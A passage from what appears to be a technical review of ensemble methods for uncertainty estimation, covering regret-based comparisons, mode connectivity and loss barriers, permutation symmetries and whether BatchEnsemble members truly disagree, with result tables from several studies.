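Paplhám and colleagues' main measure is regret, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. In regression with squared error, regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, so it excludes noise. An epistemic estimate is therefore informative, in the sense used here, if it is high where regret is high. Measuring regret requires the true probabilities, which they approximated with about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image.

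The regret score in the table measures how well each method's epistemic estimate orders the images by regret. A perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The AUROC measures how well the estimate separates CIFAR-10 images from similar photographs of other classes. The labelling column ranks the methods by how accurate a classifier becomes when the method's epistemic estimate is used to choose which images to label. All ranks are out of fourteen.

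| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Choosing images to label | Regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.902 (1st) | 1st | 0.478 (8th) |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.6% | 0.875 (3rd) | 2nd | 0.457 (6th) |
| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.822 (11th) | 4th | 0.246 (2nd) |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 94.9% | 0.834 (8th) | 5th | 0.540 (10th) |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.5 | 93.4% | 0.837 (7th) | 6th | 0.557 (12th) |

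Deep ensembles were best at detecting the unfamiliar images and choosing what to label, which fits the argument for independent training. SWAG, which stays around one solution, was much better than deep ensembles at ranking its own predictions by regret. The ranking of methods also depends on the loss that defines regret. Under the logarithmic loss, which the table uses, a single network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities was best. Under the Brier score, that network fell to thirteenth, while SWAG was first, BatchEnsemble second and the deep ensemble fourth.

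These ranks are only indirect evidence about diversity, because they do not show how much each method's members differ. The methods also make different errors, and SWAG is much less accurate, so its regrets to be ordered are different. A comparison within the deep ensemble avoids this problem, since the predictions stay the same and only the uncertainty estimate changes. Disagreement had a regret score of 0.478, while the average of the members' own uncertainty, which is supposed to represent noise, was slightly better at 0.450. When regret counted only wrong labels, the scores were 0.347 for disagreement and 0.072 for the members' own uncertainty. This supports Abe and colleagues, because the members' own uncertainty was a better guide to avoidable error than their disagreement.

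Paplhám and colleagues also tested the methods on age estimation, a task closer to regression, using photographs of faces labelled with several people's guesses of each person's age. They used the best weighted combination of each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates to decide when to withhold a prediction, and scored those decisions on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. Deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble, SWAG and both versions of dropout all scored between 0.26 and 0.27. Independent training brought no visible advantage, but the members could differ only to a limited extent because each was a small network trained on the same fixed image features. They also predicted a probability for each age from 0 to 100, so a single network already had a graded output.

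### Why regression is a different case

Abe and colleagues could do without disagreement because each of their classifiers had another uncertainty estimate. A regression network trained on squared error outputs only one number, with no estimate of its uncertainty. Replacing an ensemble of these networks with one larger network may preserve the accuracy, but it removes the uncertainty estimate. The theorem by Dern and colleagues concerns models of this kind, so it supports the claim that a larger model can match an ensemble's predictions but doesn't provide a way to estimate that model's uncertainty.

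A regression network that also outputs a variance can express its own uncertainty, somewhat as a classifier does. On the power-plant benchmark described earlier, a single network with a variance output did almost as well as an ensemble of five. So the argument that members' own uncertainty matters most can also hold for regression on familiar data.

Unfamiliar data are harder because neither kind of network has training targets there. Abe and colleagues showed that classifiers still became less certain on shifted images, but this does not establish that variance outputs also increase. If a variance output stays at the noise level it learned from familiar data, only the spread component of the total variance can indicate a larger error.

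A direct test would compare the spread of regression ensembles on familiar and unfamiliar inputs that have the same predicted noise variance. Abe and colleagues made this comparison for a Gaussian process and found that the epistemic variance added information, but all their ensembles were classifiers.

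## Whether different solutions in the loss landscape are different functions

The case for independent training assumes that networks in different basins compute different functions and that networks in the same basin compute much the same function. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by studying the loss landscape, the surface formed by the loss over all possible weights.

### The discovery of mode connectivity

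Researchers often call a trained solution a mode. Until 2018, the usual picture was of isolated valleys, partly because the loss is high on the straight line between two separately trained networks. That year two groups independently found curved paths on which the loss stays low, a phenomenon now known as mode connectivity. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used this procedure:

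1. Train two networks from different random starts, and keep their weights w₁ and w₂ fixed.
2. Choose a curve that joins them and has one adjustable point θ. The simplest choice is two straight segments, from w₁ to θ and from θ to w₂.
3. Pick a random position t between 0 and 1 on the curve, compute the loss of the network at that position, and move θ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
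4. Repeat until θ settles.

These steps minimise the average loss along the curve, ∫ L(φ(t)) dt, where φ(t) denotes the weights at position t. A smooth alternative to the two segments is the Bezier curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

The table shows the highest test error that Garipov and colleagues found along the straight line and along the Bezier curve. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

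| Network and images | Trained networks | Straight line | Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

The line between the two VGG-16 networks passes through networks with 90% error, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The curve between the same two networks is only 1.55 times as long as the line, and all the networks on it are about as accurate as the endpoints. Two searches between the same endpoints, which were 50 units apart in weight space, found different curves, with bends 29.6 units apart.

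Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from molecular physics to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two solutions and reduced the loss of each by gradient descent, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it could not slide back to an endpoint. They kept the chain evenly spaced and added networks wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path averaged 0.0046, compared with 0.0008 at the endpoints and 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 5.6% to at most 6.0%. They concluded that the solutions are better seen as points in a single connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

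In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) connected many independently trained networks through multidimensional regions of low loss. Ensembles drawn from these regions were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to distribution shift than ordinary deep ensembles. This would be hard to explain if all the networks in a connected region computed the same function.

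### The loss barrier

When the path is a straight line, researchers speak of linear mode connectivity, and they measure it by the loss barrier. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, define the barrier between weights θ_A and θ_B as

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. For the two VGG-16 networks, the training loss is 0.04 at both ends and peaks at 2.57 on the line, so the barrier is about 2.5. Two solutions count as being in the same basin if the barrier is close to zero.

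Some researchers subtract the weighted average (1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B) at each point instead. If the loss rises linearly from 0.2 at one end to 0.6 at the other, the barrier is 0.2 by the first definition and zero by the second.

The barrier also depends on the data used to measure it. Hepburn and colleagues trained small fully connected networks from different starting points and found a clear barrier on the training images. On the test images, the curve was flat where the barrier had been, because overfitting had raised the loss at both endpoints. Training settings also affect the barrier. Two copies of VGG-11, trained from the same starting point on different halves of CIFAR-10, had a barrier of 1.05 with batches of 32 images and no barrier with batches of 1,024. The number of basins that a set of training runs reaches therefore depends partly on the batch size.

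### Equal loss without equal predictions

The loss is an average over a dataset, so two networks can have the same loss but make their errors on different inputs. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy may misclassify the same tenth of the images or two tenths with no images in common. Draxler and colleagues joined residual networks and DenseNets by flat paths, and found that any two of these solutions had at most a 70% overlap in the test images they misclassified.

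The training loss also places no direct constraint on predictions away from the training data. In the earlier example f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where all training inputs are (1, 0), the loss does not depend on w₂. The solutions (2, 3) and (2, −3) therefore have the same loss, as does every point on the line between them, so the loss barrier is zero. But at the input (0, 1), one predicts 3 and the other −3, so an ensemble of the two has a variance of 9.

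Every linear model trained on squared error has a convex loss surface, so the loss never rises along the straight line between any two best solutions. When the model has more weights than data points, the predictions of a deep ensemble can still vary widely on unfamiliar inputs, even though all its members lie in one basin.

Garipov and colleagues checked whether the networks on their curves were different by ensembling one endpoint with a second network further along the curve, using ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. The test error began to fall once the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From four tenths onwards, the pair was as accurate as an ensemble of the two endpoints. An ensemble of fifty networks spaced along a two-segment path had an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the endpoints alone and 21.01% for an ensemble of three independent networks.

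This check was necessary because some paths that preserve accuracy are trivial. In an n-layer ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiplying the weights of every layer by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies the outputs by tⁿ. For any positive t, the predicted class stays the same. One can therefore shrink one network almost to zero and grow the other from there without accuracy falling below that of the worse endpoint, although the training loss rises substantially along the way. In regression, the same scaling would change the predictions. With t = 1/2, it would divide every prediction of a three-layer network by eight.

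To find a low-loss path between two solutions, Fort and colleagues started from points on the straight line between them and reduced the training loss from each point until they reached the low-loss region. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predicted labels changed substantially from one end to the other, so the two solutions were different functions even though a low-loss path connected them.

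### Measuring diversity within and between training runs

Fort and colleagues' main experiments compared networks saved at different stages of one training run with the final networks of separate runs. They used two small convolutional networks, which reached 64% and 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet, which reached 90%. Networks from the same run had similar weights and predicted similar labels. Networks from different random starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and every pair disagreed on about the same number of labels. When Fort and colleagues mapped the predicted probabilities onto a plane, each run formed its own cluster.

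Garipov and colleagues report a similar comparison on CIFAR-100. Two independently trained ResNet-164 networks assigned different labels to 19.97% of the test images. Two networks from a single run, saved while the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell, differed on 14.57%. Dividing these disagreement rates by the error rates, as Fort and colleagues do, gives diversity scores of about 0.93 and 0.66. The loss stayed low on the straight lines between successive saved networks, so networks in one connected low-loss region can disagree nearly three quarters as often as independently trained ones.

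Fort and colleagues also drew samples around a finished network in four ways:

- Random directions: move from the solution along a random direction in weight space, by varying distances.
- Dropout: switch off random units, with varying probabilities.
- Diagonal Gaussian: give each weight its own mean and variance from the last part of training, and sample it independently.
- Low-rank Gaussian: sample along the few directions in which the weights varied most during that period.

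The two Gaussians closely resemble the two parts of SWAG. Samples from all four methods stayed near the predictions of the network they came from and never overlapped with those of another run.

Damaging a network can increase its diversity, so comparing diversity alone would be unfair. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sample's diversity against its accuracy and derived two reference curves. Let a* be the accuracy of the original network, a the accuracy of the other network, and C the number of classes.

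The upper curve assumes that the two networks make unrelated errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, or when both are wrong in different ways, so the share of differing labels is

d = (1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The lower curve describes a copy of the original network whose labels flip at random, each with the same probability. That probability is also the share of differing labels, and the loss of accuracy determines it:

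d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

The table gives both curves for ten classes and an original accuracy of 90%, after division by the other network's error rate.

| Accuracy of the other network | Random flips | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.89 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1.22 |

A sample with 80% accuracy and a score of 0.56 is therefore no more diverse than a copy with random mistakes. In the experiments, the samples around one network gained diversity only as they lost accuracy. Independent networks were much more diverse at full accuracy, though their scores were still below the upper curve. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks, including a ResNet on ImageNet.

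The sampled networks were more likely to flip wrong labels than correct ones. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the best fit had a correct label flip with probability p and a wrong one with probability p^0.22. If 1% of the correct labels flip, about 36% of the wrong ones do. Disagreement around a single solution is then rare but concentrated on errors, which is useful in an uncertainty estimate. This may help explain why SWAG ranked its own predictions by avoidable error better than deep ensembles ranked theirs in the comparison by Paplhám and colleagues.

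Diversity matters most on unfamiliar inputs, so Fort and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' predicted probabilities are from their average. Up to a constant factor, it equals the mutual information Kirsch used.

| Source of the members | Divergence on house numbers |
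|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed 2.5 times as much as different stages of one run and 11 times as much as samples from the diagonal Gaussian. None of the ten classes fits a house number, so more disagreement is desirable here. Some of the difference may come from the width of the Gaussians, which depends on the training settings. Samples from a wider Gaussian would diverge more and probably be less accurate. The plot of diversity against accuracy accounts for this trade-off, but the divergences in the table do not.

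Fort and colleagues also tested the two sources of randomness in an ensemble, initial weights and data order, separately. Both produced diversity, but the initial weights contributed more. A sampler that periodically raised the learning rate to escape its current solution produced less diverse networks than independent training did, which Fort and colleagues attribute to the sampler's single starting point.

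These results show that independently trained image classifiers differ more from each other than samples drawn around one of them do, but not that separate basins cause the difference. Fort and colleagues define a mode as a unique function rather than a place in weight space, so their finding that separate runs reach different modes is about predictions.

### Different weights, same function

Exchanging hidden units and their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, and *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) writes this as an equation. If a layer turns its input z into σ(Wz + b), then for any reordering P of its units

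σ(Wz + b) = Pᵀσ(PWz + Pb)

If a permutation matrix P reorders a layer's units, the next layer can absorb Pᵀ into its weights, and the network still computes the same function. A layer with 64 units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, such reorderings. Every solution therefore has many copies elsewhere in weight space, and an ensemble of these copies would have no spread in its predictions.

Two such copies can have a high barrier between them. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x with two hidden units, whose input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Halfway along the straight line between these two solutions, both input weights are zero, and so is every prediction. If the training data are the points x = −1 and x = 1 with target 1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint.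 Counting basins would give two, although both solutions compute the same function. In the two-weight example, there was no barrier, but the functions were very different.

Draxler and colleagues use a similar exchange to explain why low-loss curves exist. Suppose the network has a third hidden unit that does not yet affect the output. It can copy the second unit and gradually take over its output weight. The second unit can then change without affecting the output, so it can copy the first unit and take over from it in the same way. Finally, the first unit copies the third and takes over from it. The original two units have now exchanged places, and the network has computed the absolute value of x throughout, so the spare unit has replaced the barrier with a flat path.

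*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by l square matrices in succession. If the input and target matrices are invertible, the set of perfect solutions has 2^(l−1) disconnected pieces, whatever the width of the layers, so a ten-layer network has 512. All of these pieces contain the same function, because a perfect fit determines the product of the matrices uniquely. The paper also proves that reordering the hidden units can join any two pieces if the layers have at least two units. It shows that a skip connection reduces the number of pieces from four to three in a network with three layers of one unit each.

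Rescaling the weights can also produce different solutions that compute the same function. For a linear network f(x) = w₂w₁x, the weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both give f(x) = x. Their average, (5.05, 5.05), gives f(x) = 25.5x. If the target is x, the squared error at x = 1 rises from 0 to about 600, and more extreme weights would raise it without limit. Two solutions can therefore have a large loss barrier between them and still compute the same function.

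### The one-basin conjecture

If many basins contain copies of the same functions, removing the copies might leave far fewer basins. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, for wide enough networks, reordering the hidden units of separately trained solutions can remove any loss barrier on the straight line between them. If so, all the solutions that training normally finds would have a version in the same basin.

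There is good evidence that pairs of networks can be linearly connected after reordering their units. In 2023, Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding these reorderings. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that these methods linearly connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Ferbach and colleagues for wide two-layer networks, but also note that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision. In one study of language models, networks that were not linearly connected generalised in different ways.

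The evidence is weaker for more than two networks at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the published results support only a weak claim, in which each pair may need its own reordering. The strong claim is that a single reordering of a network connects it to all the others. The paper found that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks widen, and describes this as the first evidence that the strong claim may hold under certain conditions.

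Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested five networks at a time. They averaged the members' weights in random proportions and measured how far the resulting network's accuracy fell below the members' average accuracy. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, the drop was 72 percentage points without alignment and 26 points after aligning each member with the first one. Aligning all five jointly reduced the drop to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and from 68 to 41 points on CIFAR-100, so the aligned networks were still far from sharing one basin.

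Even if the conjecture is true, separately trained networks can still compute different functions. Reordering a network's hidden units leaves its predictions unchanged, so two networks that disagree on a fifth of the test images still disagree on exactly those images after alignment. If alignment could place a whole deep ensemble in one basin, that basin would contain functions as diverse as the original ensemble. The conjecture is therefore a reason to doubt the number of basins as a measure of diversity, but not a reason to expect the members of a deep ensemble to collapse to the same function.

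### Symmetry in newer architectures

Transformers have symmetries beyond reordering units. To compare two positions in a sequence, an attention head uses a matrix W_Q to turn the first into a query and a matrix W_K to turn the second into a key, then multiplies the two. The result depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so transforming W_Q by any invertible matrix leaves the result unchanged if W_K is transformed to compensate. The copies of a solution therefore form continuous families and can't simply be counted.

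*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the freedom to change a transformer's query and key matrices without changing its function depends on how the network represents word order. The original transformer's sinusoidal encoding adds position information to the input and leaves this symmetry intact. Rotary encoding, now more common, inserts a rotation between the two matrices. A change to one matrix can then be cancelled by a change to the other only if the transformation commutes with every such rotation. For a head of dimension 64, this reduces the free parameters of the transformation from 4,096 to 64. After aligning transformers with a method based on these symmetries, Tran and colleagues found that linear connectivity depended crucially on the encoding. Whether two transformers appear to share a basin can therefore depend on whether the alignment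 method accounts for the right symmetries.

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found curved, low-loss paths between independently trained solutions for two other kinds of model, without first aligning the solutions. One was a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and the other was a small version of CLIP, which matches images with captions. Moving all the layers at once failed, so they moved groups of layers in an order that followed the architecture and retrained after each step. Mode connectivity is therefore not limited to image classifiers, although these experiments tracked loss and test performance rather than differences in predictions along the path.

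### How diverse an ensemble in one basin can be

Lion and colleagues studied how well an ensemble can do if all its members must share a basin. They relied on Frankle and colleagues' finding that training runs with a common early phase end up linearly connected. In one design, a single network trains for, for example, 40 passes through the data, and then five copies continue separately, each with its own data order. These ensembles nearly matched deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 but were clearly worse on harder datasets.

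In a second design, each copy was also trained by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher. Each copy's teacher was a different member of an existing deep ensemble. Matching the teacher made up 80% of the loss and the true labels the other 20%. The students stayed linearly connected even though each had learned from a network in another basin. As a control, Lion and colleagues added the same kind of distillation to an ordinary deep ensemble. The table gives their results for ResNets, with the gain from averaging calculated from the other two columns.

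| Dataset and ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| CIFAR-100, one basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100, one basin with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet, deep ensemble | 55.36% | 62.85% | 7.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one basin | 55.80% | 59.83% | 4.03 |
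| Tiny ImageNet, one basin with distillation | 58.69% | 62.61% | 3.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet, deep ensemble with distillation | 58.65% | 63.29% | 4.64 |

Distillation closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 and nine tenths on Tiny ImageNet. For vision transformers, it closed only about two fifths of the gap on CIFAR-100 and three fifths on Tiny ImageNet. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin is diverse enough for an ensemble drawn from it to compete with one drawn from several basins, although they know of no efficient way to find such an ensemble without using other basins.

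The last column looks less favourable for uncertainty estimates. Distillation made the single-basin ensembles more accurate by improving their individual members, but it did not increase the gain from averaging, which is a rough sign of useful disagreement. When both kinds of ensemble used distillation, their members were equally accurate, but the deep ensemble still gained more from averaging. Lion and colleagues also found that diversity fell as connectivity increased. Their result shows that one basin can hold a very accurate ensemble, but not that its spread would be as informative as a deep ensemble's.

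Hepburn and colleagues measured shared mistakes, which bear more directly on uncertainty. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on separate halves of CIFAR-10, under conditions that kept the copies linearly connected. They formed an ensemble from networks on the straight line between the two copies and compared it with ensembles of networks trained from different random starts. For every pair of members, they counted how often both gave the same wrong label and how often they gave different wrong labels.

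| Network and ensemble | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, linearly connected | 0.197 | 0.045 | 72.2% |
| ResNet, different starts | 0.105 | 0.081 | 78.2% |
| VGG, linearly connected | 0.196 | 0.043 | 72.9% |
| VGG, different starts | 0.112 | 0.076 | 78.0% |
| Fully connected, linearly connected | 0.245 | 0.165 | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, different starts | 0.185 | 0.206 | 53.8% |

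When two connected ResNets were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 81% of the time, compared with 56% for ResNets trained from different initializations. Disagreement between networks cannot reveal these shared mistakes. The difference in how often they shared a wrong label was smaller for fully connected networks, whose weight vectors could be almost orthogonal even when no loss barrier separated them.

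The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a basin. All the connected members lay on one line between two networks, so they could vary in only one direction of a weight space with at least many thousands of dimensions. The figures for different starts are averages over only two ensembles, and the two types of ensemble also differed in how the data was presented to their members.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lion and colleagues also found that, without distillation, ensembles in one basin do worse than deep ensembles on hard tasks. They add that Fort and colleagues sampled around fully trained networks, whereas their own members separated early and had most of training in which to diverge. In all these experiments, networks in one basin also shared part of their training, so either the basin or the shared training could explain their similarity.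 The shared training is the more plausible cause, because reordering the hidden units of independently trained networks brings them closer to a shared basin without changing their predictions. This suggests that a method with one starting point could produce more diverse members by branching earlier, even if they remained connected.

### Applying the landscape evidence to regression

The evidence from images supports the claim that training networks separately produces more disagreement than sampling around one trained network, especially on unfamiliar inputs. It does not support attributing this to the number of basins, because networks in different basins can compute the same function and networks in the same basin can compute different ones. Both points hold for regression too, since the absolute-value network and the linear models are regression examples.

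Nearly all measurements of diversity come from classification, and they are harder to apply to regression because the share of inputs on which networks predict different labels does not convert into a spread of numerical predictions. Regression networks can also have very different weights but make similar predictions. Vieira and colleagues found this on graphs, where training networks separately did not produce the disagreement that Fort and colleagues saw on images.

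The diffusion model studied by Yao and colleagues is the closest to regression among the connectivity experiments, because such models usually learn to predict the noise in an image by minimising squared error. A low-loss path between two of these models shows that connectivity extends to this kind of training. To tell whether the models would make a useful ensemble, one would also have to compare their predictions on the same noisy images, including images unlike those in the training set.

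## Whether members that share weights can disagree: BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) proposed BatchEnsemble to get the benefits of a deep ensemble with little more memory than one network needs. Its members train at the same time and share most of their weights. If shared training makes networks alike, as the landscape experiments suggest, these members should be especially alike. Two studies from January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the method works.

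### One weight matrix and two vectors per member

A layer with m inputs and n outputs has an m × n weight matrix W. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same W. Member i also has a vector rᵢ, with one number per input, and a vector sᵢ, with one number per output. Its own weight matrix is

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The vector rᵢ rescales the rows of W, and sᵢ rescales its columns. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Training adjusts W and all the vectors together.

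The network never has to build Wᵢ. For an input x, member i does the following:

1. Multiply x by rᵢ, entry by entry.
2. Multiply the result by the shared matrix W.
3. Multiply that by sᵢ, entry by entry, and apply the activation function.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and one member has r = (1, 2) and s = (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the first step gives (1, 2), the second gives (7, 10) and the third gives (7, −10). Multiplying the input by the member's full matrix, which has the rows (1, −2) and (6, −8), also gives (7, −10).

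Only the second step takes much computation, and it uses the same matrix for every member. A graphics processor can therefore stack all the members' inputs into one batch and compute their predictions in one pass, which gives the method its name.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks have 4,000,000 weights. BatchEnsemble with four members has 1,000,000 shared weights and 2,000 more numbers for each member, or 1,008,000 in total. The saving in training time is smaller if every member is trained on every example. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, training took 15 minutes for a single network, 61 for BatchEnsemble with four members, and 75 for a deep ensemble of four. Wen and colleagues instead trained each member on a different quarter of every batch, and trained for longer.

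### The original results

Wen and colleagues compared four-member ensembles of a residual network. Calibration error here is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| | One network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 96.30% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 81.02% |
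| Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | 3.27 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| Calibration error, CIFAR-100 | 9.28 | 8.99 | 8.89 | 6.82 |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy over a single network on CIFAR-10, and three quarters on CIFAR-100. But on CIFAR-100 it achieved only about a sixth of the deep ensemble's improvement in calibration. It also trained for 50% more epochs than the single network, which may account for some of its gains.

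Wen and colleagues measured diversity as Fort and colleagues had, by the share of predicted labels on which members differ, relative to the error rate. When trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images, BatchEnsemble's diversity was between dropout's and a deep ensemble's. When trained on half of the images or fewer, it was about as diverse as a deep ensemble. Their explanation is that a network trained on little data stays close to its initial weights, so members that start different stay different. Dropout was equally diverse whether trained on all, half or a fifth of the images, which fits Osband and colleagues' objection that its spread does not change with the amount of data.

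### Members that end up nearly identical

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues could not reproduce this diversity. They trained four-member ensembles of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions on ordinary images, heavily corrupted images and house numbers from SVHN.

| | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
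|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

On the house numbers, the deep ensemble's members diverged 28 times as much as BatchEnsemble's. The divergence between BatchEnsemble's members was tiny on both datasets, but it was five times as high on the house numbers as on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble's NLL on CIFAR-10 was 0.230, close to the single network's 0.237 and far from the deep ensemble's 0.152.

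In a convolutional network, standard BatchEnsemble rescales whole channels, the feature maps that pass from layer to layer. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried rescaling the entries inside each convolution filter, which needs far more parameters. The divergence rose to 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.043 on the house numbers, still well below dropout's, and accuracy fell slightly.

To rule out effects specific to convolutions, Zamyatin and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost always assigned the same label to an image, whether it was an ordinary digit, a corrupted digit or a picture of clothing. The members' weight vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they pointed in almost the same direction. The members of a deep ensemble differed substantially in both their labels and their weights. They concluded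 that BatchEnsemble behaves more like a single model than an ensemble.

### Reachable weights and reachable functions

Zamyatin and colleagues support this conclusion by proving that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny part of the weight space open to a deep ensemble. Any two rows and two columns of a member's matrix meet at four entries, a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The ratio ad/(bc) is the same for every member, because the factors from rᵢ and sᵢ cancel. In the example above, it is 4/6 for W and 8/12 for the member. Separately trained networks almost never share these ratios.

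The set of all possible choices of four 1,000 by 1,000 matrices has 4,000,000 dimensions, but BatchEnsemble has only 1,008,000 numbers to vary. The combinations it can produce therefore have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the larger space, just as a flat surface takes up no volume in a room.

But a surface can contain points that are far apart even though it has no volume. If one member has s = 1 in the last layer and another has s = −1, with everything else equal, their predictions before any bias are f(x) and −f(x). Dropout is another counterexample. Setting some entries of rᵢ to 0 and the rest to 1 makes a fully connected layer ignore some of its inputs, just as a dropout mask does. Four dropout masks are a special case of four BatchEnsemble members, yet dropout produced 11 times as much divergence as BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10.

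Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the vectors can make the same shared weights express different functions. They divided ImageNet into 100 tasks, each with its own classes, and trained the shared weights on the first task only. For each later task, they trained new vectors and a new final classifier. This worked better than adjusting only the batch normalisation for each task, even when both methods had the same number of parameters.

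An unrestricted choice of weights doesn't guarantee disagreement either. The members of a deep ensemble can reach every point in the weight space, but on graphs they still learned nearly the same function. The proof shows that BatchEnsemble's members have a more restricted choice of weights than a deep ensemble's, but how much they disagree depends on which of the available weights training finds.

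Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that training might make the members alike because the rank-one changes are small relative to the shared weights and are overwhelmed by the gradient signal common to all members. Only the claim about the gradient fits the reported settings. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of rᵢ and sᵢ from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The product of two such numbers has a standard deviation of 0.75, so the changes were large at first. Two members would have started with a cosine similarity of about 0.64 and ended near 1, which means that training removed most of the difference between them. Confirming that the shared gradient is responsible would require tracking the vectors during training.

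### Results on tables and time series

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on five tabular datasets and two time series. They used ensembles of ten small networks, and for regression each network output a mean and a variance. For the time series, they built BatchEnsemble into a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. BatchEnsemble was about as good as a deep ensemble in accuracy, NLL and calibration, and usually better than dropout. On both time series, it had the lowest prediction error and the lowest NLL.

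They also measured the error on only the most certain predictions, to check whether the total uncertainty ranked predictions by difficulty. On the tabular regression tasks, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both ranked predictions better than dropout or a single network.

Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) adapted BatchEnsemble to tabular data in *TabM*. TabM trains 32 members together, and across 46 datasets it predicted better than the other neural networks they tested. An otherwise similar model with 32 fully separate networks did worse, so sharing weights helped.

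TabM also provides evidence that members with shared weights can differ. On four datasets, Gorishniy and colleagues found that the individual members overfitted but their average generalised much better. In regression, this can happen only if the members' predictions differ. In the version they examined, each member had its own output layer and a single vector of its own, at the input of the first layer. They left measuring uncertainty to future work.

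### Spread and error on the California data

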